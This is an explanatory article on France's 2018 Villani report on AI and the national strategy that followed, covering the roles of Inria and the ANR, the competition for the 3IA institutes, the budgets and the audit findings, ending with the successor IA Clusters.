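# The 2018 Villani report, the AI for Humanity strategy and the mandate of France's national research agency

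## What the Villani report proposed for AI research

The Villani report is a policy report on artificial intelligence that the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered to the French government in March 2018. Villani had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and was a member of the National Assembly. President Emmanuel Macron drew on the report for a national strategy, AI for Humanity, which he announced on 29 March 2018. Inria, a public research institute, coordinated the research part of the strategy, and the public funding agency, the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), ran competitions for the money.

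Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, employs researchers whose work ranges from theory to transfer into industry. The ANR is a funding agency. It invites researchers to submit projects, asks other scientists to judge them, and pays for the ones they rank highest. The state created it in 2005 under the research ministry, and since 2010 it has also handled higher education and research for the "Programmes d'investissements d'avenir", the state's large investment funds. ANR (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of proposals now win funding. The share was much lower when Villani began work, which matters for what he proposed.

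Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani the mission on 8 September 2017. It was planned for four months but ran until 8 March 2018 because the subject proved complicated. Villani had a team of six: four from the Conseil national du numérique (the government's advisory council on digital matters), an armaments engineer from the defence ministry, and Marc Schoenauer, a research director at Inria.

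Villani (2018) has six parts: an economic policy built around data; research; work and employment; ecology; ethics; and inclusion and diversity. Five annexes cover education, health, farming, transport, and defence and security. The research proposals fill Part 2, which is about twenty pages long.

### A shortage of people

Part 2 of the report begins with research staff. Very good researchers produce much of the progress in AI and also train the next generation, and the big technology companies were hiring them. Villani pointed out that France had long done well in the field. In the 1980s Japan's industry ministry chose Prolog, a French programming language, for its "fifth generation" computing programme. Yann LeCun, one of the leading figures in deep learning, is also French, though he had worked in the United States for years.

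French researchers had long been leaving for foreign universities because of pay and working conditions. Now companies were also hiring them within France. Facebook was enlarging its Paris laboratory, and Google had just announced one there. Villani saw this as a sign of the quality of French science but also as a threat to it, and compared the loss of researchers to a water table running dry. People who wanted to start a company also went abroad to do it, mostly to the United States. A beginning researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani wanted the state to at least double starting salaries, but admitted that no public employer could match the technology giants.

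Teaching suffered as well. Master's programmes in AI were turning away brilliant students because the lecture rooms were full, and the new private courses were of uneven quality and had no research behind them. Villani had consultants' estimates of the worldwide shortage of data scientists, but Part 2 gives no count of the researchers France had lost. Olivier Ezratty, a technology writer, noted in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a long critique published on Opinions Libres just after the report came out, that the figures on the brain drain were poor.

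The rest of the diagnosis concerns organisation. French AI researchers work in universities, in the "grandes écoles" (selective schools outside the university system) and in several national bodies: Inria, the CNRS, which covers every science, and the CEA, which began with nuclear energy and moved into digital technology. Villani saw weak links between disciplines and between academic research and industry. Research on medical AI, for example, needs mathematicians and doctors to work together, however good they are separately. Villani asked whether the scattering of researchers had caused the weakness and left the question open, but his proposed remedy largely assumes that it had.

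Ezratty disagreed with Villani. He wrote in Opinions Libres that AI research teams have between two and fifteen people, that American laboratories are just as dispersed, and that new ideas come from the dispersion. Neither he nor Villani offered much evidence beyond examples. Villani's case looks stronger for bringing different disciplines together than for bringing AI researchers together, since a physician and a machine-learning researcher need to learn a fair amount of each other's subject before they can do anything new together.

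### The 3IA institutes

The main proposal was to create four to six "instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle", or 3IA institutes, spread across the country and linked in a single network. Existing universities or research bodies would host them. Each would choose a few fields of application that were already strong locally, such as health, law or ecology, and try not to duplicate the others. Villani wanted them to be "free zones" for AI, with looser rules than those that ordinarily governed French public research.

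Researchers could join the institute in four ways. Fellows would work there full-time, on secondment from the civil service or on contract, with a good salary and a budget for doctoral students and postdocs. Associate fellows would keep their existing post and come part-time, with a salary supplement and money for a small team. Affiliates would be permanent researchers from related fields whom the fellows co-opted, and they would have to at least attend seminars regularly. Visitors would come for three months to a year, all at once or spread over several years. Senior and junior researchers could hold any of these positions.

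In return, the institutes would ask for one or two teaching modules a year, help running a seminar and, from those who wanted them, conversations with companies. One or two modules is not much teaching for institutes also meant to relieve the crowded master's courses. Villani suggested that postdocs could teach company staff and master's students could help teach undergraduates.

Companies could join the institute at three levels. A permanent member would pay a yearly lump sum and could post its own engineers to the institute; the fee would vary with the company's means, so that large groups would not be the only members. An affiliated member would pay less and send people to seminars, much as firms do at the Technion, the university in Haifa that Villani cited as an example. An occasional member would pay a flat price for some hours of a researcher's advice. Would-be entrepreneurs could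 come for a short stay to test an idea. Framework contracts would cut the time needed for the formalities of a joint project, including intellectual property, to about a week.

Villani gave administrative rules as much importance as money. He wrote that foreign researchers could not make sense of the layers of French administration, and that French researchers abroad knew about them all too well from friends. He therefore proposed that the institutes hire and buy as freely as a foundation does, use purchasing cards, and check travel costs only afterwards. They would also help newcomers with residence permits, housing, schools and a job for a partner. He wanted the institutes to have their own computing power, including access to a supercomputer built for AI.

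The state would pay for running costs, support staff, and a few chairs and projects. Beyond this base funding, it would match private money euro for euro. Villani gave no amounts. A week after the launch, a deputy asked him for the cost at a session of OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), he replied that the team had done many calculations but had deliberately left them out, because the budget lines differed so much in size that adding them up would hide more than it showed. That is a fair reason for omitting a grand total, but a weaker one for not giving the cost of a single institute. The omission left the government to decide how large the institutes would be.

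The report gives a Canadian example alongside the proposal. Canada's 2017-2018 federal budget put 125 million Canadian dollars (about €80 million) into an AI strategy, with 40 million each for Montreal and Toronto and 25 million for Edmonton. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research managed the fund. IVADO, a data institute in Montreal, had 93.6 million from a separate federal programme and 110.4 million from the private sector, which was a precedent for combining public and private money on a large scale.

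Montreal had not stopped the drain, though. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) records Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, telling French parliamentarians, including Villani, that companies were making students such strong offers that some were tempted to leave before finishing their degrees. One local start-up, Element AI, was hiring ten people a week at doctoral level. A successful cluster also creates good jobs outside the university, so Villani's institutes would have had the same problem if they had worked as he hoped.

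Ezratty's heaviest criticism was of the institutes' structure. He expected them to become "usines à gaz", needlessly complicated machinery, on top of Inria, the CNRS and the CEA. Opinions Libres lists schemes that already tied French laboratories to firms: CIFRE contracts, under which companies employ doctoral students, the Carnot label for laboratories that work with industry, and the regional "competitiveness clusters". Villani had partly anticipated this objection. He wanted existing institutions to lead each project to avoid multiplying structures, and he told OPECST that in many cases the institutes would bring together forces already in place.

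But if the people are already there, the institutes add only money and lighter rules, and Villani had no power to relax the rules himself. Ezratty reported that there was already resistance over salaries. He also accused the mission of an old French habit of assuming that research leads directly to innovation. That criticism seems only half fair, because company engineers and researchers would work side by side every day in the proposed institutes.

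### What they would study

Villani wanted the institutes to work on more than machine learning, but not to do a little of everything. He argued for continuing research in some less visible fields (knowledge representation, the semantic web, distributed AI and game theory), partly because the next breakthrough might come from one of them and partly because the American giants were concentrating on other areas.

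Villani singled out the validation and certification of AI technologies as strategic, with the aim that everyone concerned could trust the results. This area includes mathematical proofs about a system, explainability (being able to say why it gave a particular answer), transparency, causality and fairness. French computer scientists are strong in program proof, which means showing mathematically that software does what it should, and Villani expected major advances if they joined forces with AI researchers. As a warning, he cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages soon after its launch in 2016.

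Villani had fairly ordinary uses of AI in mind, such as health, banking and housing. He told OPECST that he worried about growing inequality, deliberate manipulation and clumsy use, and that neither the singularity nor machines becoming autonomous would be a danger for a long time to come. Ezratty, by contrast, called research on artificial general intelligence the elephant in the room, since DeepMind was already working on it and was about to open a laboratory in Paris. He was less enthusiastic about explainability, writing in Opinions Libres that nobody explains to us why ordinary software has refused a bank card, and that researchers all over the world were already working on the problem. He also quoted Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS, who drew loud applause at the launch conference when he warned that France should not become the specialist in ethics while the Chinese and the Americans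 specialised in business.

A more practical weakness is that Villani did not require applicants for an institute to work on trust themes such as certification or explainability. They would have to show that their project was interdisciplinary, would strengthen teaching, had premises and had commitments from local companies.

### A call, in spite of everything

Villani proposed choosing the institutes through a competition. Candidates would submit a short application, and those who were shortlisted would submit a full one to the same jury. The jury had to be international and independent, or the institutes would have no legitimacy. In the first round, it could mainly consider the spread of regions and subjects. A second call could follow if the jury found the full applications too weak.

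Under the regional criterion, the jury can't simply choose the best applications, because it must also spread its choices across the country. Ezratty recalled in Opinions Libres that an early version of the competitiveness clusters plan had fewer than ten clusters, and that regional politics had raised the number to 71.

The larger difficulty is that Villani had attacked project funding only a few pages earlier. Public research is supposed to make up for low pay with freedom. He argued that project funding had taken away that freedom, because researchers spent more and more time applying for money they would almost certainly not get and assessing their colleagues' applications. A footnote gives success rates of around 12% for the ANR's calls of 2016 and 2017, and under 5% for one European scheme.

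The 12% figure may be slightly low. Berson's (2017) report for the Senate's finance committee, *L'Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR) et le financement de la recherche*, gave 11% for 2014 and 2015 and 15% for 2016. The rate had still fallen from 25.7% in 2005 to below the 20 to 25% that scientists generally think reasonable. Between 2009 and 2015, the agency's money for competitive calls fell from €650 million to €390 million while applications kept rising. Tensions were high enough that the ANR's committee on mathematics and theoretical computer science, the fields closest to AI, resigned.

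Villani answered the contradiction by arguing that this call would not repeat the fault, because it would create large instruments for the medium and long term, with renewable funding for at least seven years. He compared the process to the one for an earlier programme, the "Instituts de convergence", and said that one of those institutes, DATAIA, already met almost all the criteria for a 3IA institute.

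The answer has some merit. One application that supports a whole institute for seven years takes much less time per researcher than a series of small ones, and a short first-round application spares most unsuccessful applicants most of the work. But the ANR had already been selecting in two rounds since 2014, and though Berson found that this had reduced the workload, researchers were still discouraged. Researchers outside the four to six institutes would also have the same chance of success as before when they applied. Berson's remedy for the same complaint was more direct and would reach more people. It was to restore the agency's funding for competitive calls to €650 million within three years.

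The network needed a centre to organise shared seminars and teaching material, work out the administrative exemptions once for everyone, and give foreign partners a single point of contact. Villani did not name a candidate, but he asked rhetorically who was better qualified than a research institute whose mission was scientific excellence in the service of technology transfer and society. Ten pages earlier, he had described Inria in nearly the same terms. He confirmed to OPECST that the report implicitly referred to Inria and that the government had since said so openly, adding that Inria would not steer the whole system.

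Villani's team included an Inria research director, so the choice of Inria as coordinator was bound to raise questions. Ezratty thought that researchers' requests in general had fared better than other people's because of who sat on the mission. Inria may well have been the right coordinator, but Villani did not argue for it over the CNRS or the CEA, and he named no operator for the call.

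## How the strategy divided the work between Inria and the ANR

Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. He promised more than €1.5 billion over his five-year term (Cassard, 2019, *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Nearly €400 million of that would come from a new state fund, the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie, and pay for calls for projects and innovation challenges. His four priorities were talent and research, opening up data, funding for sectors such as health and transport, and the political and ethical debate about AI.

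Macron followed Villani's research proposals closely. Inria would coordinate a national programme built around four or five institutes in university centres, where Villani had asked for four to six. Individual chairs would bring in leading researchers, and higher education would double its capacity to train people in AI. Macron also suggested an independent international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

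*Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, adds that the money for attracting researchers would be distributed through calls for projects, on the model of "Make Our Planet Great Again", Macron's earlier scheme for climate research. In describing the speech, both Cassard and Campus France name Inria but not the ANR, even though running calls for projects is the ANR's ordinary business.

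### Who did what

The details came eight months later, on 28 November 2018, when the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, presented the research strategy with Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, and Guillaume Boudy, according to the newsletter of the research programme, RNIA. Boudy headed the SGPI, the Prime Minister's general secretariat for investment, which oversees the state's large investment funds.

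The press dossier for that day, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), aims to keep France among the world's top five countries in AI and make it the European leader in AI research. Under the strategy, Inria would propose actions and coordinate the bodies carrying them out. It would also provide scientific and technical expertise to every part of the national strategy, lead the network of 3IA institutes, help develop international cooperation and support start-ups coming out of public research. To do this, it would set up a programme directorate, a strategic committee with the other national research bodies, and an international monitoring committee. It would report to the ministers' steering committee on AI once a year.

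The dossier has no such list for the ANR, but its tasks appear on different pages: it would tell each shortlisted institute the most it could expect from the state, receive the applications for chairs, and open a programme for joint laboratories with companies. The clearest description of its job is in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's supreme audit court. For the programmes in its charge, the ANR issued the call, formed an international jury, proposed a list of winners to the Prime Minister, signed the contracts, paid out the money and monitored the work. It also had independent experts review the results along the way.

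This made the ANR what French administrators call an "operator", a body that runs a funding programme for the state without setting its goals. Part of the institutes' money came from the third "Programme d'investissements d'avenir" (PIA3), through an action for "priority research programmes". The rest of the state's share came from the research ministry's budget.

Inria could propose what the state should fund but could not award the money. The ANR could organise the judging but had no say over whether France should have institutes, or how many. The Prime Minister made the final decision on the winners.

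In practice the division was less clear. The ministry planned for Inria and the ANR to launch the call for chairs together. In 2021 a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty questioned both bodies about the strategy. At one Assemblée nationale hearing, the questioner told Inria that it played a key role and asked for a progress report. At another, the ANR was asked to review the strategy and its own part in it.

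Some of the work went to bodies other than Inria and the ANR. GENCI, the state's high-performance computing company, bought the supercomputer that Villani had wanted, and the CNRS ran it. The machine, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 with a power of 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion operations a second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit. Extensions raised this to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022, but the Cour des comptes found that demand exceeded supply after each one. Inria still had some influence because it chaired the alliance of research bodies that recommended how AI researchers should get access.

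The ministry's dossier left out several measures that Villani had thought essential, including "free zones" with lighter rules and a doubling of starting salaries. Macron had acknowledged the salary problem in his speech, though, saying that France was attractive partly because, in Campus France's translation, "we are cheaper than many others". The dossier did promise to let researchers spend half their time on a private project, up from a fifth. The Cour des comptes later judged that France had attracted fewer researchers from abroad than it had hoped. People in the field blamed salaries and the lack of help with settling in, which Villani had wanted the institutes to provide.

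### Coordinator and candidate

Inria advised the state on its AI strategy and would lead the network of institutes. It also competed for a place in that network, as the first lead of PRAIRIE, the Paris institute.

Neither the ministry's dossier nor the court's account of the first phase describes this as a conflict of interest or suggests that Inria used its position to help PRAIRIE. The conflict is an inference from Inria's two roles. The division of labour did protect the choice between bids, because the ANR formed the jury and handled the applications, and the Prime Minister had the last word. But a coordinator can also influence what the state asks for before a competition, and afterwards it reports to ministers on institutes that include its own.

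Macron named Inria coordinator of the research part in March 2018, and the ministry did so in November 2018. In April 2019, Inria (2019) was already presenting Bertrand Braunschweig as director of the mission. The Cour des comptes writes that Inria received the role in June 2019, two months after the jury had chosen the institutes, which would mean that Inria was not yet coordinator while it was a candidate. June 2019 is probably when the formal paperwork came through. The state renewed the mission by letter in April 2024 and extended it to higher education.

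### How much money

The government's research budget, as the research ministry published it in November 2018, ran to 2022:

| Item | Total (€ million) | From the French state (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3IA institutes | 300 | 200 |
| Attracting talent | 80 | 70 |
| Cooperation, including with Germany | 115 | 115 |
| Computing | 198 | 115 |
| Research with companies | 130 | 65 |
| "Grands défis" (innovation challenges) | 200 | 100 |
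| **Total** | **1,023** | **665** |

The ministry advertised a billion euros for research, but €358 million of that was to come from companies, the European Commission and other partners.

Some lines in the table are hard to follow. It shows €200 million of state money for the institutes, while the text of the same dossier gives them a dedicated budget of €100 million. The ministry does not explain the difference, which may be what universities and public research bodies would contribute. The ministry also promised the ANR an extra €100 million for AI projects, but the table has no line for it. This money probably falls under "cooperation", since the joint programme with Germany was to cost €3 million a year, or €15 million over five years, which leaves exactly €100 million in that line.

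The Cour des comptes drew up a different table in 2025, covering the state's money for the whole first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022:

| Part of the strategy | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
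| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** |

The ministry's €665 million for research and the court's €445 million cover different items, so the gap does not show that research lost a third of its money. The court puts the "grands défis" under the economy and does not list the ANR's extra €100 million among the main research schemes. Without those two items the ministry's figure falls to €465 million, which is close to the court's, though neither body does this calculation. Slides published by AFIA, the French association for AI, give €700 million for research, and Cassard describes the entire €1.5 billion as support for research.

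Research received more money than planned, although the strategy as a whole received about a sixth less. Much of the increase may have come from work with companies. The ministry had set aside €45 million for the Carnot institutes and the technological research institutes, two networks of laboratories that work with industry. According to the court, they spent about €160 million. If all of that counts as state money, the extra €115 million makes up most of the €143 million increase for research, and little of the increase came from the institutes and chairs that the ANR selected.

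### What the auditors found

These figures are approximate. The government had paid for the first phase mostly by moving money out of existing budgets and funds, so that it could make announcements quickly and would not need new schemes. As a result, nobody could easily tell how much of a general fund had gone to AI. The officials in charge had not kept a full record, and in 2025 they had great difficulty reconstructing one for the Cour des comptes. The court could not establish a reliable figure for private money, which Campus France had reported as €500 million.

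More than twenty bodies were directly involved in running the first phase, and their roles were not always explicit. The court sorts them into five groups: coordinators, leaders of one part of the strategy, operators, monitoring ministries, and bodies that carried out the work. Inria belongs to two groups because it both led the research part and did some of the research. Defence, with more than a quarter of the money, stayed under the armed forces ministry and never really joined the rest of the strategy.

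A national coordinator was supposed to oversee the whole strategy. The first held the post from February 2018 to November 2019, in the Prime Minister's digital service. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the economy ministry. The coordinator had little staff beyond a deputy to oversee nine ministries and €1.5 billion, which may help to explain why officials gradually stopped collecting the indicators that would have shown the strategy's progress. The court recommended new indicators in April 2023, in an earlier audit of the research part, and the government adopted them in 2024, two years after the first phase had ended.

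The ANR had a modest role in governing the strategy. The original steering committee included the coordinator, the SGPI, the nine ministries, the digital service, Inria and the national health data platform. The ANR joined the discussions in October 2021, when the government created a second committee that included the operators. By then it had already run the competitions for both the institutes and the chairs. Keeping an operator out of decisions about goals is defensible, since it makes the agency more neutral when it runs competitions. But it also meant that the people who knew most about how the calls were working had no regular part in those decisions.

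The court also found that the state's reliance on successive time-limited calls risked scattering research further and discouraging long-term plans. Villani had made the same complaint about research funding in general. The ANR could do little about this because it did not decide how long the money would last.

Higher education did worst. Macron had promised to double training capacity, and the government planned €128 million for courses below doctoral level but committed none of the money, so the first phase had no dedicated programme for the overcrowded master's courses. The 3IA institutes did some teaching, but it was not their priority. In October 2021 the Prime Minister announced the launch of a separate €77 million research programme on digital technology and education, but the state cancelled it after more than two years of preparation.

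### The "grand défi" on trustworthy AI

The government created a separate programme for certifying AI systems, work that Villani had left optional for the institutes. In July 2018 the Conseil de l'innovation, a government council that sets priorities for innovation policy, launched two "grands défis" (grand challenges) on AI, funded by the Fonds pour l'innovation et l'industrie. One was about medical diagnosis, and the other was about how to secure, certify and ensure the reliability of systems that use AI. Each was to have a programme director managing about €30 million over three years, so this work ran separately from the ANR's competitions for institutes and chairs.

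The second challenge funded Confiance.ai, a set of software tools for industry; Prissma, a platform for research on the safety and security of self-driving vehicles; and an effort by Afnor, the French standards body, to get more companies into the European and international committees that write AI standards. The Ministère de l'Économie (2021) described Confiance.ai as a public-private partnership for certifying critical systems, and named Renault, Valeo, Airbus and Safran among its members. Confiance.ai put more than a hundred software components online, at varying stages of maturity, and published a white paper in October 2022.

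That output is solid for engineers who build cars and aircraft, but it less clearly addresses Villani's concern with fairness and explanation in ordinary uses such as banking and housing, where the main danger is an unjust refusal. In 2018 the wording covered systems that use AI, but it later narrowed to "critical" AI systems. The Cour des comptes found that both challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the monitoring of money and results then became patchy.

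### What became of Villani's recommendations

For its 2025 audit, the court classified Villani's recommendations by how far they had been carried out. After seven years and two phases of the strategy, about a third were still largely to be carried out. The court relied partly on the national coordinator, who has little reason to judge the strategy harshly, so the true share outstanding may be higher. A recommendation counted as carried out if the state had mostly done what Villani asked, whether or not it worked.

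The research proposals fared better than the others. In the first phase, the government did little about training or helping the industries that AI would change most, and the court warned that this could leave France with a damaging delay. The second phase, announced in November 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, was meant to spread AI through the economy, but 65% of its €1,055 million budget was for research and higher education, and 1% was for helping companies adopt AI.

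## The ANR's call for interdisciplinary AI institutes

The ANR opened the competition for 3IA institutes on 25 July 2018, four months after Macron's speech. The state would spend €100 million on them by 2022, according to the ANR's press release for the launch, *Appel à manifestations d'intérêt pour la constitution d'Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018). Universities had until 28 September to find partners, get promises of money and apply. More than half of those nine weeks fell in the summer holidays. The ANR allowed two more weeks for partners' letters stating what they would contribute.

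### What an institute had to be

The ANR's call, *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), allowed only a public university or research body to lead an institute. Companies could be partners but could not receive the state funding.

Every institute had to work on "core" AI, such as machine learning and symbolic reasoning, on fields that build on it, such as computer vision and robotics, and on applications. The applications had to include at least one government priority: health, transport, defence and security, the environment, public administration, or manufacturing in partnership with Germany. The ANR's *Précisions sur l'appel à manifestations d'intérêt 3IA* (2018), a set of clarifications for applicants, allowed no additions to this list. Lawyers could take part, but law, one of Villani's examples, was not on the list and so could not be an institute's main application.

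Most of the research would come from chairs, which gave named scientists a budget for doctoral students, postdocs and equipment. A chair could be full-time or part-time, much like Villani's fellows and associate fellows. The institute would propose the holders and the international jury would approve them. Holders could be local or junior, so the chairs were not only for bringing people back from abroad. An institute could spend at most a quarter of its budget on other projects.

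The call ruled out institutes "without walls" and required each one to bring its teams together on a single campus by a stated date. The ANR then allowed teams to stay on different campuses in the same city if they had a good reason, such as needing to be in a hospital, but a network of sites in several cities was still inadmissible.

Applicants also had to plan to at least double the number of students they trained in AI, from first degrees to doctorates, and chair holders had to help with the teaching. But the state's grant could not pay for courses. The ANR clarified that universities would have to pay for them, and companies for continuing education. The government never released its separate money for AI courses.

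The call required companies to commit at least 20% of an institute's budget before it applied for its label, with a "realistic" target of 33% after three years. Each institute also needed a start-up programme with an ambitious numerical target, standard contracts, and one representative to negotiate with companies and handle intellectual property. Having a single representative met part of Villani's wish for quick formalities, but the call offered none of the exemptions from ordinary administrative rules that he had wanted. Public researchers would stay with their existing employers and give the institute half or all of their time.

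### A third each

The participating public bodies had to provide at least a third of an institute's budget and companies at least another third, so new state money could cover at most a third. The ANR expected budgets of €10 million to €20 million a year.

An institute with a budget of €15 million a year, for example, would get at least €5 million from its universities and research bodies, at least €5 million from companies, and at most €5 million from the state. Over the initial four-year term, the state would pay up to €20 million. Five institutes of that size would use the whole €100 million. If companies started at the permitted 20%, they would pay €3 million a year, and the public partners would have to cover the other €2 million because the state's share could not rise.

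Much of the public third was not new money, because universities could count staff time or the use of their equipment. Companies could also contribute in kind if an auditor could trace the value, but money from local authorities did not count.

Villani had wanted more generous terms, with at least seven years of funding instead of the call's four, and matching money on top of base funding from the state. Under the call, part of the grant would also match what companies had paid, but the ceiling of one third applied to all state funding, including the chairs. In the example above, €5 million from companies could bring in €5 million from the state in total, whereas under Villani's plan it would have brought in €5 million in addition to the base funding.

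### The jury and its choice

The ANR checked only whether applications were admissible. An international jury then assessed and ranked them and sent its report to a steering committee of state representatives, chaired by the research minister. The committee proposed a list, the SGPI gave its opinion, and the Prime Minister chose the sites that could go on to the second stage. Each site then wrote a full application, with a scientific programme and a first set of chairs, for the same jury. The procedure was close to the one Villani had suggested.

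The first-stage application ran to ten pages at most, and the jury had eight criteria for judging it:

- coverage of the different themes in AI
- coherence of the scientific strategy
- number of researchers of high international standing
- scientific output
- viability of the plans for carrying out the overall strategy
- viability of the projections for equipment, training and business development
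- commitments from partners
- adequacy of the budget

None of the criteria concerns ethics or safety, although Villani had called the certification of AI systems strategic. The call mentions codes of ethics only as rules of conduct for assessors and grant holders. The ANR did ask institutes to involve the humanities and social sciences and to help the public understand AI, so applicants interested in ethics or safety could pursue them, as Toulouse did. Nicholas Asher, who led the Toulouse project, lists explainability, reliability and fair data among its main challenges in a presentation of the institute, ANITI. The applicants chose to include this work, and under the written criteria a bid without it would have lost no marks.

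Aude Billard of the Ecole polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne chaired a jury of thirteen, none of whom worked at a French institution. Some members had ties to companies with an interest in the outcome. Joëlle Pineau worked partly for Facebook and Kate Crawford partly for Microsoft, and the ANR's list of members, *Jury*, gives Google as one of Fei-Fei Li's affiliations. All three companies supported the Paris bid, PRAIRIE, according to Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)*. These ties don't show that anyone was partial, and the call bound every assessor to the ANR's rules on conflicts of interest. A jury of this standing without such ties would have been hard to find, because the big companies employ so many of the field's leading scientists.

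Four sites reached the second stage on 6 November 2018. The ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* gives an A+ to PRAIRIE, then led by Inria, and to ANITI in Toulouse. It gives an A to MIAI in Grenoble and 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice. The list omits unsuccessful bids, so it does not show how many sites applied or how much lower the others were rated.

The four sites submitted their full projects in February 2019. After hearings in April, the jury recommended all four projects and made recommendations on each site's themes. The Gouvernement's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019) announced the result on 24 April. Health was a priority application at all four institutes and the environment at three, which is much more overlap than Villani had wanted.

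The government announced that the four institutes would share at least €75 million from PIA3, up from the €50 million planned in the call, but it did not publish a sum for each. If public partners and companies each matched that sum, the total would be at least €225 million, or an average of about €14 million a year per institute. The jury would review the institutes after two years, and the state could then adjust their funding.

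### Paris-Saclay

The most surprising absence was Paris-Saclay, the large university south of Paris that hosts DATAIA, which Villani had thought almost ready for the label.

In its 2025 audit, the Cour des comptes blamed the selection method, which it found had given less weight to the institutions' structural strengths than to the projects they presented, whereas a private investment fund would have examined the institutions. This may have led to the rejection of major universities such as Paris-Saclay and tied the institutes to themes that risked going out of date before the work had properly started.

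The written criteria partly support the court. Only two of the eight, the number of leading researchers and their scientific output, directly measure what a site already has. Most of the others concern its plans, its budget and its partners' promises. When the government announced the winners, Boudy gave a different account, in which the institutions counted for a good deal. He said the jury had identified the most advanced and most visible sites, with the most fully developed strategies.

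It is hard to say who is right without the rejected bids' marks. Villani may have been correct about DATAIA, since meeting the conditions for a label is easier than winning a competition for one. But the call had provided for four or five institutes and the state created four, so a lack of places does not explain why Paris-Saclay lost. A second institute so close to Paris may have seemed excessive, although geography was not among the criteria.

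The court's alternative, judging institutions on their existing strength, also has a drawback, because it would favour the largest universities every time. Nice might well have lost to Paris-Saclay on those terms. But the policy was meant to build a few very strong centres, so leaving out one of the strongest candidates was a real risk. Paris-Saclay's researchers could still apply for the individual chairs that the ANR offered outside the institutes.

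### What the institutes produced

Sources give different starting dates for the institutes. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Philippe Pradal said that 3IA Côte d'Azur had begun on 1 September 2019. The Cour des comptes reports that the four institutes signed their contracts in the summer of 2020 and effectively started work in 2021 at the earliest. These dates probably mark successive stages, in which the institutes first organised themselves, then secured their grants, and only later had full teams. If so, the jury's two-year review was due at about the time the work was getting under way.

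The four institutes eventually had 150 chairs: 48 at PRAIRIE, 47 at Côte d'Azur, 31 at MIAI and 24 at ANITI. The number of chairs did not correspond to the jury's marks, since ANITI had an A+ but only about half as many chairs as Côte d'Azur. If the institutes had spent the €75 million only on chairs, each chair would have received €500,000 over four years. That is enough to pay for a small team but is unlikely to bring a star researcher back from an American company. Only 8% of the chairs, about twelve, were international.

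Most of the figures on results come from Inria, which coordinated the network and had led one of the institutes. Inria estimates that in four years the institutes and their more than 150 partners, mostly companies, brought together over 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. The training figure is given without a 2018 baseline, so it does not show whether the institutes doubled their student numbers as the call required.

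The institutes also formed more than a hundred partnerships with companies, according to the Cour des comptes. Their record on start-ups was poor, with only three created of the six they proposed. Inria's Startup Studio, a programme for founders across public research, helped to create more than 60 between 2020 and 2024. The comparison is rough because the Studio had far more projects to draw on, but three companies from four institutes still falls short of the call's "ambitious" target.

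The court still counted the institutes among the successes of the first phase. Universities had begun to plan for AI as a field, whereas before they had tended to pursue whatever extra funding was available. But the court criticised what came afterwards, and repeated its argument from April 2023 that four years of funding was too short. The funding also compared badly with the support for similar centres in Germany. A succession of short grants makes it harder to build large teams or to give anyone lasting responsibility for results. Villani had expected the institutes to avoid this problem, but they only partly did, because they had four years of money and no certainty about what would follow.

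The court underplays two advantages of calls for proposals. They let the state stop funding a weak institute, and they give rejected sites another chance.

### From institutes to clusters

In November 2021 the government announced a successor to the institutes, the IA Clusters, under the France 2030 investment plan. The new label would also cover AI centres that had developed outside the 3IA network, and it put more weight on teaching. The ANR did not publish the call until 15 June 2023, when the institutes' first four years, counted from the earliest starting date, were nearly over. Bridging funds kept the institutes running in the meantime.

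The ANR's *IA Cluster*, the agency's account of the process, describes two rounds. The first was for the four existing institutes, which skipped preselection. Their applications arrived in September 2023. After hearings in October, the jury approved two and asked the other two to rescale their projects. It accepted the rescaled projects in December. The second round was for all other applicants. Sixteen sites sent letters of intent, and eight of them submitted full applications. In January 2024 the jury approved three of these, rejected three and asked for revisions to the other two. It approved the revised applications in April.

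Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had sat on the 2018 jury, co-chaired the new jury with Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing. Six of its sixteen members had served in 2018. This time several members worked in France, and the jury included specialists in education as well as AI. Its criteria now covered environmental impact and inclusion, but still included no separate criterion for safety.

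The state changed the terms before the selection was complete. It had eventually adopted the seven-year term Villani proposed, but now shortened it to five years and cut the budget to €360 million, from €500 million according to the ANR or €450 million according to the court. On the ANR's figures, the yearly amount barely changed, from about €71 million to €72 million, so the clusters mainly lost two years of funding.

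The Gouvernement published the nine winners and their grants in May 2024:

| IA Cluster | Lead institution | Earlier status | Grant (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres | 3IA institute | 75 |
| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 3IA institute | 70 |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Centre outside the 3IA network | 70 |
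| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | Centre outside the 3IA network | 35 |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | None | 30 |
| DATAIA-Cluster | Université Paris-Saclay | Centre outside the 3IA network | 20 |
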